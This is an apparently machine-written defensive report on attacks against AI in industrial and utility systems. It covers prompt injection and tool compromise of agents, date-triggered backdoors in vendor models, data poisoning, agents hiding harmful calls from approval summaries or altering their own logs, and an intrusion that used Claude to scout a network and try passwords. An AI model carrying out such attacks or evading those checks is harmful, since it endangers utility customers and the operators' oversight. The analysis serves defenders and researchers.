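**Least privilege** means giving each agent and tool only the access its task needs. It works even if the attacker fully persuades the model. An agent that can read tank levels and has no write access can still give bad advice, but it can't change a setpoint. The July 2026 tests showed this by accident. Models in the AG2 framework still wrote the harmful calls, but the component that carries out calls rarely completed the outgoing ones, and attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 23% to 26% in nine other frameworks. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 for its low rate, because a different configuration could let the calls through.

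A utility can apply the principle by splitting the work between two agents. The first reads contractors' reports and manuals and has no tools that change anything. It passes a few fixed fields, such as a pump number and a fault code, to the second, which can write work orders but never sees the original text. An attacker can still supply a false fault code but can no longer insert instructions that make the second agent do something else. Tool servers need limits as well, because an altered weather tool does far less harm if it runs on a computer that holds no other passwords.

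Allowing only **approved tool versions** would have protected anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to a version before the malicious one. However, the supporting packages a tool relies on may still change after the tool itself is pinned. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server that the security firm Corelight had pinned to one exact release. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages because the program that launched it kept fetching them from a public package library. A self-spreading attack hit MCP-themed packages in that library in June 2026.

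Corelight then froze five servers completely, including their supporting packages, and started them 457 times over two weeks without any changes. But frozen software stops receiving security fixes, and one of the frozen servers had 40 outdated packages. Freezing also doesn't work for a tool that runs on its publisher's computers. If a tool was malicious from its first version, freezing it keeps the malicious code in place, so someone has to review the tool before approving it.

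**Checks on each call** compare the agent's next action with a set of rules. For example, a rule that accepts any target between 3 and 8 metres for the north tank would stop a target of 1 metre, but it would accept the tampered value of 4 that replaced the operator's 6. To catch that, the check has to compare the call with the original request, which is easy when the operator typed a number and much harder when he asked for "a sensible schedule". The guidance from ASD's ACSC also recommends confirming the agent's identity and permissions at every call, which would close the gap in its scheduling scenario. None of these checks can detect what a tool does after it receives a correct call.

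**Human approval** helps if the person sees the actual call. The winning attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition hid the harmful action from the agent's final answer, so an operator who approves a summary may approve an action it leaves out. The approval screen should take the tool, the tank and the number directly from the pending call. The agencies add that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Reserving approval for the few actions that matter makes sense, because an operator who must confirm hundreds of routine calls a day will probably stop reading them.

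**Revoking credentials** ends an attacker's access once the utility knows about it. The guidance favours credentials that expire when a job is complete, so a stolen one becomes useless sooner. These credentials protect less against a hijacked tool, because the agent keeps giving it fresh ones until someone removes the tool. Revocation can also take a lot of work. In one week, the MCP servers on Corelight's test workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall. After a compromise, the owner would have to change the credentials for every system the servers could reach.

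For a utility that can adopt only one of these measures, the best choice is to remove write access wherever the agent can do its work without it. This limits the harm from persuasion, altered code and stolen agent credentials. Where the agent must have write access, the utility needs several of the other measures together, because each misses some attacks.

### What remains after the agent stops

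Tool compromise is probably the easiest of the three attacks to reverse. The model is unchanged, so the utility can switch off the agent, disconnect the tool and restart with a genuine one, perhaps within an hour. If the attacker used documents or memory, the utility also has to delete the false entries, which is simple if the store records who added each one and when.

As with an altered model, none of this reverses what the agent has already done. A setpoint stays at its new value until someone changes it back. A contractor may already have taken a pump apart because of a false work order. The attacker keeps any emails and passwords he has received. After npm stopped offering postmark-mcp, the copies on users' computers kept sending out emails, and The Stack reported that users still had to remove the package and change any credentials it might have exposed.

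Liu and colleagues saw some agents repair their own damage. A few DeepSeek and Claude models carried out a harmful instruction, noticed from the result that it conflicted with the user's request, and tried to reverse it, for example by restoring a deleted file. An agent can do this only if the action is reversible and the result reveals it, and neither is true of sending a hidden copy of an email.

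The clean-up can therefore take much longer than the repair. Suppose the agent issued 40 work orders a day and the compromise lasted eight days, as with postmark-mcp. Someone has to check 320 orders, find out which ones crews have carried out, and inspect the equipment they worked on. The utility also has to keep any false reports the agent wrote in that time out of training data. The agent's log may not help, because a compromised tool can report one action and perform another, and an agent with write access to its logs can alter them. The guidance recommends keeping agents from writing to logs and sorting their actions in advance by impact and reversibility, so that irreversible ones need a person's approval.

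## From altered AI behaviour to physical harm

A compromised model or agent can hurt someone only if its wrong output reaches the equipment and if the safeguards in between also fail. Industrial plants had such safeguards long before they used machine learning, because sensors, software and people also fail without an attack.

Suppose an AI system sets the pump speed at a large pumping station, and an attacker makes it command a speed that would burst a water main under a street. The local controller may block the command, because engineers have given it a maximum speed that no command can exceed. If the command gets through, an alarm sounds when the pressure leaves its normal range, and the operator slows the pumps. If the operator doesn't, the safety instrumented system trips the pumps (shuts them down) at a higher limit, ideally using its own pressure sensor and controller. Finally, a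 relief valve opens under the pressure of the water, with no software for anyone to alter. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, says a trip should not normally reset itself, so the pumps should stay off until someone restarts them.

### Layer of protection analysis

Safety engineers estimate how well such safeguards work with layer of protection analysis, which industrial companies developed in the 1990s. CCPS, a professional centre for chemical process safety, describes the method as a simplified one that works in orders of magnitude. The analyst picks an accident, estimates how often the event that starts it occurs, and multiplies by the probability that each layer fails when needed:

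accident frequency = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here f is the number of starting events per year and each p is one layer's probability of failing on demand. Take a station whose AI sends 0.1 dangerous outputs a year that get past the controller's limits, an operator who misses 1 in 10 alarms, and a trip that fails 1 time in 100. Leaving out the relief valve, the result is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

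or one in 10,000 years. If the attacker also silences the alarm on which the operator depends, the operator's probability of failing becomes 1, and the result is 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000 years.

These inputs are realistic for a station that nobody is attacking. HSE does not let a company claim that an ordinary control system fails less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. It assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to act correctly 1 time in 10, or at best 1 in 100 where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) uses a simple formula for a trip's average probability of failure, multiplying the rate of hidden faults by half the time between tests. A trip that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years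 and is tested every year has an average probability of failure of 0.02 × ½ = 0.01.

An attack mainly changes the starting frequency, because the attacker decides when the dangerous output occurs. With the alarm silenced, the attacker's first attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the trip. Even a hundred attempts don't make success likely, because the trip either has a hidden fault or it doesn't. If it works the first time, it will probably work again, and each shutdown gives the engineers another reason to look for the cause.

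An attacker would do better to wait until the trip is out of service. An agent that handles work orders may have that information and may also be able to postpone the trip's tests. Stretching the test interval from one year to two would double the trip's probability of failure to 0.02 without the attacker touching the safety system.

### When one compromise removes several layers

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. CCPS counts a safeguard as an independent protection layer only if it can stop the accident regardless of what started it and what the other layers do. Attackers benefit from anything two layers share, such as a sensor, a server or a password.

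Operators are often less independent of the control system than they appear. Chambers, who assessed such analyses for HSE, writes that the regulator gives no credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm. If the pumping station's alarm comes from the same control system that accepts the AI's commands, a strict assessor would have arrived at 0.001 even without an attack.

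Layers can also fail together by accident. At the Buncefield fuel terminal in England in 2005, two level instruments on one tank failed, so neither the alarm nor the overfill protection worked, and the overflowing fuel exploded. The international standard for safety systems in the process industries, as quoted in HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, rules out sharing a device whose failure could both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Falsifying a pressure gauge shared by the AI, the alarm and the trip would both create the danger and disable the protection.

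| Route | What one compromise can affect together | What usually still works |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A control model and an attack detector that learn from the same historian | Fixed limits, trips and relief valves, which don't learn from data |
| Model manipulation | Every model on one server or from one vendor and, if the file runs code, anything that computer can reach | Safety controllers on a separate network, and mechanical protection |
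| Tool compromise | Every setting the agent can write, perhaps including setpoints, alarm limits and work orders, or every system that reads a falsified sensor | A trip with its own sensor and no connection to the agent, and mechanical protection |

An attacker who poisons two models at once needs some luck or a lot of knowledge, because the control model must make a dangerous error and the detector must miss it. Kravchik and colleagues' attack on water-treatment data comes close to this, since the false tank level that misleads the controller is also the signal the detector has learned to accept. Tool compromise needs less coordination. An agent with permission to change both a pressure setpoint and its alarm limit can remove two layers of protection with two ordinary tool calls, which is a good reason never to give one agent both permissions.

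None of the three routes normally reaches a separate safety system. The exception would be a plant that uses AI in the safety function itself. Some local controllers already run a small model that helps keep equipment in a known safe state. If the plant relies on such a model instead of a fixed trip, altering the model removes the layer meant to catch errors made elsewhere in the plant.

### Triton and the limits of separation

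In 2017, intruders moved through the office and control networks of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East to its supposedly separate safety system. They installed malware called Triton on the safety controllers in June and again in August. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a research institute controlled by the Russian government. The malware gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, so they could have stopped it from shutting the plant down in an emergency.

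The controllers had strong protection against accidental faults. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that each contained three processors that ran the same program and voted on every decision. The controller removed any processor that disagreed with the other two. This protects against a flipped bit in one processor, but not against an attacker who changes the program that all three run.

A physical key on the controller should have prevented such changes. The controller accepts no new program when the key is set to "run", but the plant had left the key in "program" during normal operation. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the safety system was also connected to the operations network, against best practice. Dragos describes such shared networks as common, partly because they save wiring and let the control room display the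 safety system's data.

The plant discovered the attack because the malware had bugs. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down safely, and an investigation then found the intruders. If the malware had worked as designed, the plant could have kept running with a safety system that the attackers controlled.

Disabling the trip would not have caused an accident by itself. In the pumping example, it raises the accident frequency from 0.0001 to 0.01 a year. Silencing the alarm as well raises it to 0.1, leaving only the relief valve as protection. Dragos considered a plant shutdown far easier to cause than physical damage. To cause damage, an attacker has to know where in the process a missing trip would lead to an uncontrolled state that no mechanical protection would stop, and probably can't learn all of that through the network.

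Triton involved no AI, and an attacker who gets that far into a plant hardly needs to alter its AI. However, AI gives plant operators new reasons to make the kind of connection that the Triton attackers used. A model that predicts equipment failures is more accurate with readings from the safety system's sensors, and someone may connect the safety system's network to the model's network to supply them. The FBI recommends a one-way gateway for any application that needs data from a safety system, so that readings can leave but commands can't enter.

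### Fast and slow harm

A trip is most useful against a **wrong control action**, such as the excessive pump speed, which can do damage within seconds or minutes. The pressure passes a clear limit, and the trip responds faster than a person could. CISA and its partner agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. In such cases, protection depends mainly on the fixed limits and the safety system.

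**Slow equipment damage** may never cross an alarm or trip limit. If an altered scheduling model starts a pump twelve times a day instead of four, each start is normal, but the pump accumulates three years' worth of starts in one. No alarm sounds and the trip does not activate. Maintenance staff may notice the wear, or a program that counts starts may flag the change, perhaps months after the attack began. Layer of protection analysis is little help here, because it counts failures on demand and this damage does not trigger the protection layers.

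A **missed fault** causes harm only when the equipment fails. A poisoned detector that no longer recognises a failing bearing does not damage the bearing, but it removes a layer of protection without the operators knowing. CISA and its partners describe a fictional model meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk they list is that a wrong prediction leads the company to replace equipment too early. An attacker would probably want the opposite error, in which the model reports nothing and the generator breaks down in service. The company may still find the fault in time if it keeps inspecting its generators on a fixed schedule, but may miss it if it has cut inspections because the model seemed reliable.

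A **bad forecast** mostly costs money. Suppose poisoned load data makes a forecast 6% too low, an error as large as the one estimated earlier for the regression model. On a grid with a peak demand of 20,000 megawatts, the operator is 1,200 megawatts short, about the output of a large power station. The operator will see demand exceed the forecast and can buy more power. If that power costs €100 per megawatt-hour above the normal price for four hours, the extra cost is €480,000, and no customers lose power.

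The forecast becomes dangerous when there is no more power to buy. The operator then has to use the reserve it keeps in case a power station breaks down. Until it rebuilds that reserve, an ordinary breakdown may force it to disconnect customers.

### Simultaneous failures on a grid

Grid operators generally plan for the sudden loss of any one major element, such as a power station, a transformer or a long-distance line. Engineers call this the N−1 criterion. After such a loss, the operator has to rearrange the flows on the remaining lines and bring up other generators so that the grid could survive another. This may take half an hour or more, and the grid is vulnerable to a second loss until it is done.

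The criterion works because unrelated failures seldom coincide. If two lines each fail at random once a year, and the operator needs an hour to adjust after either failure, one will fail within an hour of the other about 2 × 1/8,760 times a year, or once in 4,380 years. Planners allow for some double failures with an obvious common cause, such as two lines on the same towers, but they can't pay for enough spare lines and power stations to cover every possible pair, let alone every group of ten.

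The figure of 4,380 years doesn't apply to an attacker who can switch off both lines, because the attacker chooses when they fail. Like the calculation for the silenced alarm, this one fails because it multiplies probabilities that are no longer independent.

AI could provide the common cause if many sites run the same model. If a vendor's model controls equipment at 40 substations and the vendor's build system adds a backdoor that responds to a date, like the one in *SilentCall*, all 40 copies will misbehave on the same day without a signal from the attacker. Shutting down is usually the safe choice for a single site, so each site's protection might work perfectly and disconnect its equipment to prevent damage, but 40 disconnections at once could still black out a region.

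This scenario requires models that act on their own. If the 40 models only advised, dozens of operators would have to accept the same strange advice within the same hour. A utility or regulator can also reduce the danger without finding the backdoor, by releasing updates to a few sites at a time and by not letting one vendor's model control more equipment than the grid can safely lose. Staged updates won't help if the backdoor is set to trigger after the rollout ends, so limiting each vendor's share is more dependable.

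### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

CISA and its partners assume that AI will sometimes be wrong, whether or not it is attacked. They advise keeping language models out of safety decisions because these models may fabricate plausible but false information, and because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. They add that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for OT.

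In the guidance, the agencies ask for different kinds of human approval depending on what the AI does. When the AI only recommends something, staff can put it through the plant's existing procedure for changes. When the AI updates the control logic itself, the agencies want the system to have built-in points where it brings in a person, triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state.

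One-way data transfer out of the OT network, which the agencies also prefer, prevents intruders from using the AI system as a path into that network. Bad advice can still reach the control system, for example when an operator types in the AI's schedule each morning. The model can also still receive false readings, because they are sent out along with the genuine ones.

The last safeguard is a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. Under the guidance, operators should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant stops using the AI, and write instructions for bypassing it. Manual operation has also helped in attacks that did not involve a utility's AI. After coordinated cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems in 2026, utilities kept the service safe by running it manually, according to Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens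 PLCs*. Manual control works only while staff know how to do it, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode those skills.

### How well operators catch wrong advice

Most of these safeguards end with a person, so they depend heavily on how often that person notices a mistake. CISA and its partners warn that staff may rely too much on AI or misread its output, but they give no measured rates. HSE's 1 in 10 figure is a planning assumption for an easier task, in which an operator in a well-designed system receives a warning and has to act on it. For safety-related alarms, HSE also expects a clear written response that is always the same.

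A wrong recommendation usually comes without a warning. Operators have to suspect the error themselves, work out the right answer and overrule a system that may have been right every day for three years. People probably do this less reliably than they respond to a well-designed alarm. If operators missed half of all dangerous recommendations instead of a tenth, the accident frequency in the pumping example would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0005. A plant that has no evidence about its own operators should probably set the probability of a miss to 1, as HSE does when an operator isn't independent.

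False alarms make the operator's task harder. Suppose a detector checks the plant 1,000 times a day and wrongly raises an alarm 1% of the time, producing ten false alarms a day, or 300 a month. If one real fault occurs each month, only about one alarm in 300 is genuine, and an operator who ignores them all will nearly always be right. An attacker who can make a detector oversensitive could therefore make operators less likely to act on a real alarm, without having to hide any faults.

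Giving operators independent information helps more than telling them to be careful. Chambers describes the "crosschecks" that British guidance introduced for fuel storage, in which an operator checks for a hazard without relying on the control system, can act on it, and leaves a record that an auditor can inspect. CISA and its partners similarly suggest training staff to verify AI output with other sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. Before accepting an unusual schedule, someone at the pumping station could read a mechanical pressure gauge on the main, which an attacker can't change even if they control every number on the screen.

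### Attacking the equipment directly

An attacker who wants to damage a pump can also bypass the AI and attack the controller directly. The FBI notes that cyberattacks caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, years before utilities had language models or agents.

In the Mexican water case, the intruder used commercial AI to try to reach the equipment. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the attack from more than 350 recovered files, most of them AI-written attack scripts. The intruder broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 with no apparent plan to attack OT. He had Anthropic's Claude explore the network, and within hours it had identified a server linking the office and industrial systems and flagged it as a valuable target. A single password protected the server's login page. Claude compiled a list of default and utility-specific passwords and tried them automatically.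 None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into the OT network.

An ordinary password stopped the attack before it reached any of the safeguards described at the start of this section. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques and concluded that AI had mainly saved the intruder time and made the OT network visible to someone who wasn't looking for it. That is a cautious reading of one failed attack, which might have gone further at a utility with a default password on the same kind of server.

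By August 2026, attackers were targeting the controllers themselves. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory with CISA, the FBI and the US energy and environment agencies, concerns a widely used family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers at level 1. The attackers look for controllers exposed to the internet and use AI to write scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. These scripts can read and change a controller's memory, configuration and program. The agencies believe the attackers are mainly studying their targets and testing their tools to cause disruption later. The agencies report no physical damage from this activity.

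The listed targets include models that serve as safety controllers. A plant that uses one manufacturer's controllers for both normal operation and safety may have the same weakness in both layers. HSE recommends using different technology, manufacturers or software for layers that must be independent, which makes one tool less likely to work against both.

Where a controller is exposed, attacking it directly is simpler than using any of the three routes through AI. The attacker doesn't need training data or a copy of the model, and doesn't depend on how a language model interprets a sentence. He also faces fewer safeguards, because a controller can reject a command from an altered AI, but someone who rewrites the controller's program can delete its maximum speed limit. In either case, the attacker still has to get past the safety system and the relief valve.

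The AI becomes the more attractive target when the controllers are well protected. A utility may have no path from the internet to its pumps and still accept model updates from a vendor, or let an agent read contractors' reports. One altered vendor model can also affect many utilities, whereas an intruder normally has to find and enter each network separately. A bad schedule looks like an AI mistake, so the utility may spend weeks adjusting the model before it suspects an attack. By contrast, the NSA and its partners can give defenders specific signs of a direct attack, such as controller changes made outside maintenance hours or without a matching work order, although an altered agent with access to the work-order system could create that order.

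### The incident record

In the infrastructure incidents that Dragos, the NSA and the FBI describe, attackers either used AI as a tool or used no AI. None of them shows an attacker altering an infrastructure operator's own AI through data poisoning, model manipulation or tool compromise. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, also records that the attackers in that case used AI.

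Attackers have used two of the three routes outside critical infrastructure. The text planted for DeepSeek's model was data poisoning, and the postmark-mcp package was tool compromise, but neither affected a physical service. The closest infrastructure case is the 2018 cyberattack on a US load-forecasting provider. Researchers cite it as a reason to worry about poisoned forecasts, though they don't present it as a case of poisoning.

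The lack of known incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Few utilities had AI worth attacking until recently, so there was little opportunity for such incidents. A utility might also have had one without recognising it, since a poisoned forecast looks like an ordinary forecasting error and pump damage caused by an attack looks like normal wear. The Triton attackers were in the plant's safety system in June 2017 but went undetected until August, when a bug in their own software exposed them.

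## How severity is scored and why published rankings disagree

The severity of a route in a given deployment is the product of four terms:

severity = a × b × s × H

Here a is the probability that an attacker gains the access he needs within a year, and b is the probability that he then makes the AI behave as he intends. The probability that the resulting output gets past the safeguards is s, which layer of protection analysis tries to estimate. H is the harm that follows, and a simple version of it is

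H = n × (h₀ + h₁t)

where n is the number of sites affected, h₀ the immediate harm at each site, h₁ the harm for each further day and t the dwell time in days. For a dormant backdoor, only the days after it activates count. On a power grid, H can grow faster than n when many sites fail at once.

Suppose a load forecast that is 6% too low costs a grid operator €480,000 on each day the error matters. If nobody notices for 30 such days, the harm, H, is €14.4 million. If an attacker has a 2% chance per year of reaching the load records, a 50% chance of then shifting the forecast as planned and an 80% chance of getting the result past the staff, the severity is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 × €14.4 million, or about €115,000 a year.

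The 2% is a guess. The severity would be €11,500 if the true figure were 0.2%, and €1.15 million if it were 20%. Measuring b perfectly would not narrow that hundredfold range.

### Measured terms and guessed ones

| Term | Data poisoning | Model manipulation | Tool compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access (a) | A guess for a plant's archive; an estimate exists for Wikipedia's text | A guess that depends on one vendor's or utility's security | Partial evidence: nine of 11 marketplaces accepted a test server, and attackers have got malicious tools installed |
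| Altering behaviour (b) | Measured on recorded plant data, simulated grids and language models of up to 13 billion parameters | Measured in laboratories, where the attacker can retry in private | Measured most often, with rates from under 1% to 95% |
| Passing the safeguards (s) | Borrowed from ordinary faults | Borrowed from ordinary faults | Borrowed from ordinary faults |
| Dwell time (t) | Unknown for infrastructure | Unknown for infrastructure | About eight days in one case, in office software |
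| Sites affected (n) | One plant, or every buyer of a model trained on the poisoned data | One server, or every customer of a vendor | One agent, or every user of the tool |

The experiments mostly don't measure what happens after the AI's output, so an analyst has to estimate s from figures such as HSE's for missed alarms. Only b has plenty of numbers, so comparisons of the routes tend to rely on it.

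### Comparing attack success rates

An attack success rate is an estimate of a probability. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing such rates. Both rates must refer to comparable attackers, goals and definitions of success, and each test must measure what it is meant to measure. The paper gives the example of a drug trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

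Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do things it should refuse. They leave out attacks on a model's parameters or fine-tuning because those need a different set-up. But the two conditions are reasonable for any pair of rates, and a rate for poisoned training data and one for false tool descriptions will rarely meet them.

Retries are one reason published rankings disagree. Suppose an attack works in 10% of single attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working on any target, an attacker with ten tries succeeds against 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of targets. If the attack always works on one target in ten and never on the others, ten tries still succeed against only 10%. A paper that reports single attempts would show the same 10% in both cases. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect with 100 harmful prompts. As they made the model's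 output more random, the average success rate for single attempts stayed mostly flat, but the rates for individual prompts changed a great deal.

Researchers also count success at different points in an attack. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of web agents in which hidden instructions diverted the agent in up to 85.7% of cases, but the attacker achieved the final goal in 16.7%. In another study, the agent retrieved the attacker's planted record 81.2% of the time and carried out the attack 62.6% of the time. Two further studies both report an average success rate of 84.30%, but they count different events. One averages across 13 models and the other across three areas of use.

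Of the 86 papers on threats that Shahriar and colleagues reviewed, 66 give a success rate or a similar score as their main result. Only 19 of those also report how well the agent did its normal work under the same attack. The papers use 124 benchmarks or datasets in total, and 93 of these appear in only one paper each.

Measures of severity differ more between attack routes than within one. Ozbek and colleagues measured how far a detector's F1 score fell, Souly and colleagues measured how unpredictable a model's text became, and Lin and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model lost when a bit was flipped. None of these is the rate at which an attack produces the action the attacker chose. When researchers report that rate for a backdoor, they usually count only attempts made after the model has been altered, so the rate excludes the chance that a filter would have removed the poisoned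 records before training.

Small tests add statistical uncertainty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such tests give wide uncertainty ranges and unreliable comparisons. It focuses on rare events, where the problem is worst. If an agent resists all 100 independent attacks in a test, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%, because a system with that rate would pass the test about one time in 20.

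### A score that adds five factors

Some security teams score threats with points instead of probabilities. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 57 threats to systems that use MCP. It used DREAD, a Microsoft method that gives up to 10 points each for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability (how easily an attacker can find the weakness). A total of 40 or more out of 50 counts as critical.

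Prompt injection scores the full 50 points, tool poisoning 46.5, compromised datasets or software dependencies 25.5, and training-data poisoning 25. The table doesn't rank model manipulation because it has no separate row for tampering with a model's parameters. It also doesn't give tool compromise a single rank. A trusted tool that turns malicious after an update, as postmark-mcp did, scores 34.5, and a malicious tool that passes for a legitimate one scores 21.

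The problem with adding scores is that a threat can rate as high even when one of its scores is zero. Huang and colleagues give weak access control on stored data, one of the 57 threats, a 0 for reproducibility, which they label "difficult or impossible". Its other scores still bring the total to 25, the same as training-data poisoning and enough to count as high. The severity formula multiplies instead, so a probability of zero makes the severity zero.

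The points also rest on judgement. Huang and colleagues followed the severity scores in a published list of 25 MCP vulnerabilities for threats to the language model and to tools and data stores, but relied on their own understanding for some of the other threats. They then used tool poisoning's high score as a reason to test it, so those tests aren't an independent check on the ranking.

Almost half of the 21.5-point gap between tool poisoning and training-data poisoning comes from discoverability, where tool poisoning gets 10 and training-data poisoning gets 0. That scoring makes sense from the attacker's side, but a utility might prefer to score how hard the corruption is for its own staff to find, because a hidden fault stays in place longer. If the two threats differ in visibility to staff as much as they do to attackers, training-data poisoning would get 10 and tool poisoning 0.

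| Scoring | Tool poisoning | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 46.5 | 25 |
| Without discoverability | 36.5 | 25 |
| With discoverability reversed | 36.5 | 35 |
| Reversed, and with poisoning's damage raised from 5 to 10 | 36.5 | 40 |

The last row is defensible for some plants. A damage score of 5 means disclosure of information, which is a poor description of a poisoned detector that no longer recognises an attack. Training-data poisoning ranks ninth in the published scores among the 13 threats that Huang and colleagues list for the language model. It rises to seventh if discoverability is reversed for all 13, and to joint third with the higher damage score. A utility whose agent can only read documents could equally justify a lower damage score for tool poisoning.

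### What OWASP's score and the catalogues measure

The 2025 draft of OWASP's scoring system for agentic AI starts with the 0-to-10 score that security staff already give to ordinary software flaws. It averages this with a second 0-to-10 score for features that can make an agent more dangerous, such as autonomy, memory and tool use. It then adjusts the result according to whether anyone is known to have exploited the flaw.

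Before that adjustment, a flaw rated 9 in an agent rated 8 scores 8.5. A small pump model has almost none of those features and might be rated 1, so the same flaw in it would score 5, even if the model sets the pump speed directly. This method is sensible for comparing agents with each other, which is the system's purpose. But a utility that used it to compare an agent with a control model would underrate the control model, which is closer to the machinery.

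MITRE ATLAS, a US non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI, groups techniques by the attacker's goal, from reconnaissance to final impact, but does not rank threats. Carroll's 2025 conference paper, *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository*, applies ATLAS to infrastructure along with a database of AI risks that MIT collected from published frameworks.

Carroll chose poisoning as the only worked example because earlier research suggested that an attacker could corrupt 0.01% of a dataset for about $60. A search for "poisoning" found three of the database's 1,520 entries and five techniques in the ATLAS search tool. Only one of the five techniques involves poisoning training data, and the others concern network traffic or search-engine results. Carroll shows that an engineer without security training can look up threats and countermeasures this way, but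 gives no severity scores and does not examine tool compromise. Counts of catalogue entries wouldn't substitute for severity scores, because they depend on how finely the editors divide each kind of attack.

### Who puts which route first

**Tool compromise** has the most support as the top threat among companies that build or secure agents. In March 2026, NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on the security of AI agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary of the comments written for a US think tank, calls indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an agent reads) "the consensus #1 threat". Several organisations argued that a model's own resistance isn't enough and that every agent needs at least one fixed rule enforced outside the model. Two policy groups cited attacks that got past defences more than 90% of the time when adapted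 to them.

However, NIST had asked about agents, so respondents were likely to focus on ways of attacking them. Many respondents also sell identity checks, monitoring or isolation for agents. Their experience is relevant, but their agreement doesn't amount to 80 independent measurements. Their agreement also concerns prompt injection, which is only one form of tool compromise.

Analysts who worry about shared suppliers and long delays rank **data poisoning** first. Hershkovitz (2026) makes this case in *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for INSS, an Israeli security research institute. An attacker can corrupt a public dataset or model that many organisations will later use, without breaking into a protected network. One corrupted resource can then reach defence, energy and transport together, and may stay dormant until a crisis. Banerjee and Aarne also consider poisoning the main danger.

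Hershkovitz gives three reasons for concern about infrastructure: a model can mismanage a whole network at once, its errors look like normal variation, and faults spread between connected sectors. A poisoned forecast could leave a grid short of power in a heatwave, or make the operator commit too much generation and disturb the grid's frequency and voltage. In transport, a few compromised vehicles could upload false sensor data and bias a whole fleet's shared navigation model.

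These mechanisms are plausible, but none of Hershkovitz's four main examples involves a power grid or a water system. The examples are a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, demonstrations on Wikipedia and an image dataset, a Russian-linked network that spreads content AI systems may absorb, and a study of drug-dose predictions. The safeguards described earlier would also limit some of the predicted harm. In Hershkovitz's account, for instance, excess generation leads to automatic safety shutdowns, which disrupt supply but protect equipment.

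The primer's definition is also unusually broad, covering tampering with finished models and with the document stores a running AI retrieves from. Under the definitions used here, the first is often model manipulation and the second is tool compromise. Hershkovitz's warning about infrastructure operators who reuse the same open image-recognition model is therefore as much about altered models as about bad data.

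Few people argue that **model manipulation** is the most severe threat under that name, partly because other people's categories include it. The argument for ranking it first is that an attacker who can write to a vendor's model has the control to test the altered version until b is close to 1, then let the vendor deliver it to every customer. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an overview of attacks on agents, cites studies in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived later adaptation and carried over to new tasks. The objection is that a is probably small at a well-run vendor, although the dispute over tampering showed that nobody knows how small.

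Much of the disagreement arises because people focus on different terms of the formula. The companies that wrote to NIST see agents that are easy to reach and mislead, so a and b are high. Hershkovitz is more concerned with n, the number of organisations affected, and t, the time before anyone notices. Both could be right about their own terms and still have no basis for comparing the products of the formula.

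### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act names

The list of attacks in Article 15 of the EU AI Act is not ordered by severity, so it does not support ranking poisoning above the others. The article requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, technical measures must address data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components used in training), inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

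Article 15 doesn't name tools, and the EU adopted the Act before Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. An instruction hidden in a tool's description could count as an input designed to make the model err. The general duty to withstand interference by outsiders probably covers altered code in a tool that the provider supplies with the system. A tool that a utility connects later is less clearly covered, because the article concerns how the provider designs and develops the system. Article 25 requires providers to make written agreements with suppliers of tools and components, but it exempts most tools and components that are free and open-source, and many MCP servers are open-source.

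The article also applies to less infrastructure AI than its wording suggests. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that only schedules pumps to save electricity may fall outside that definition. The Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, which would exclude most of the attack detectors that researchers have poisoned.

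As of October 2026, these duties don't yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### How one route leads to another

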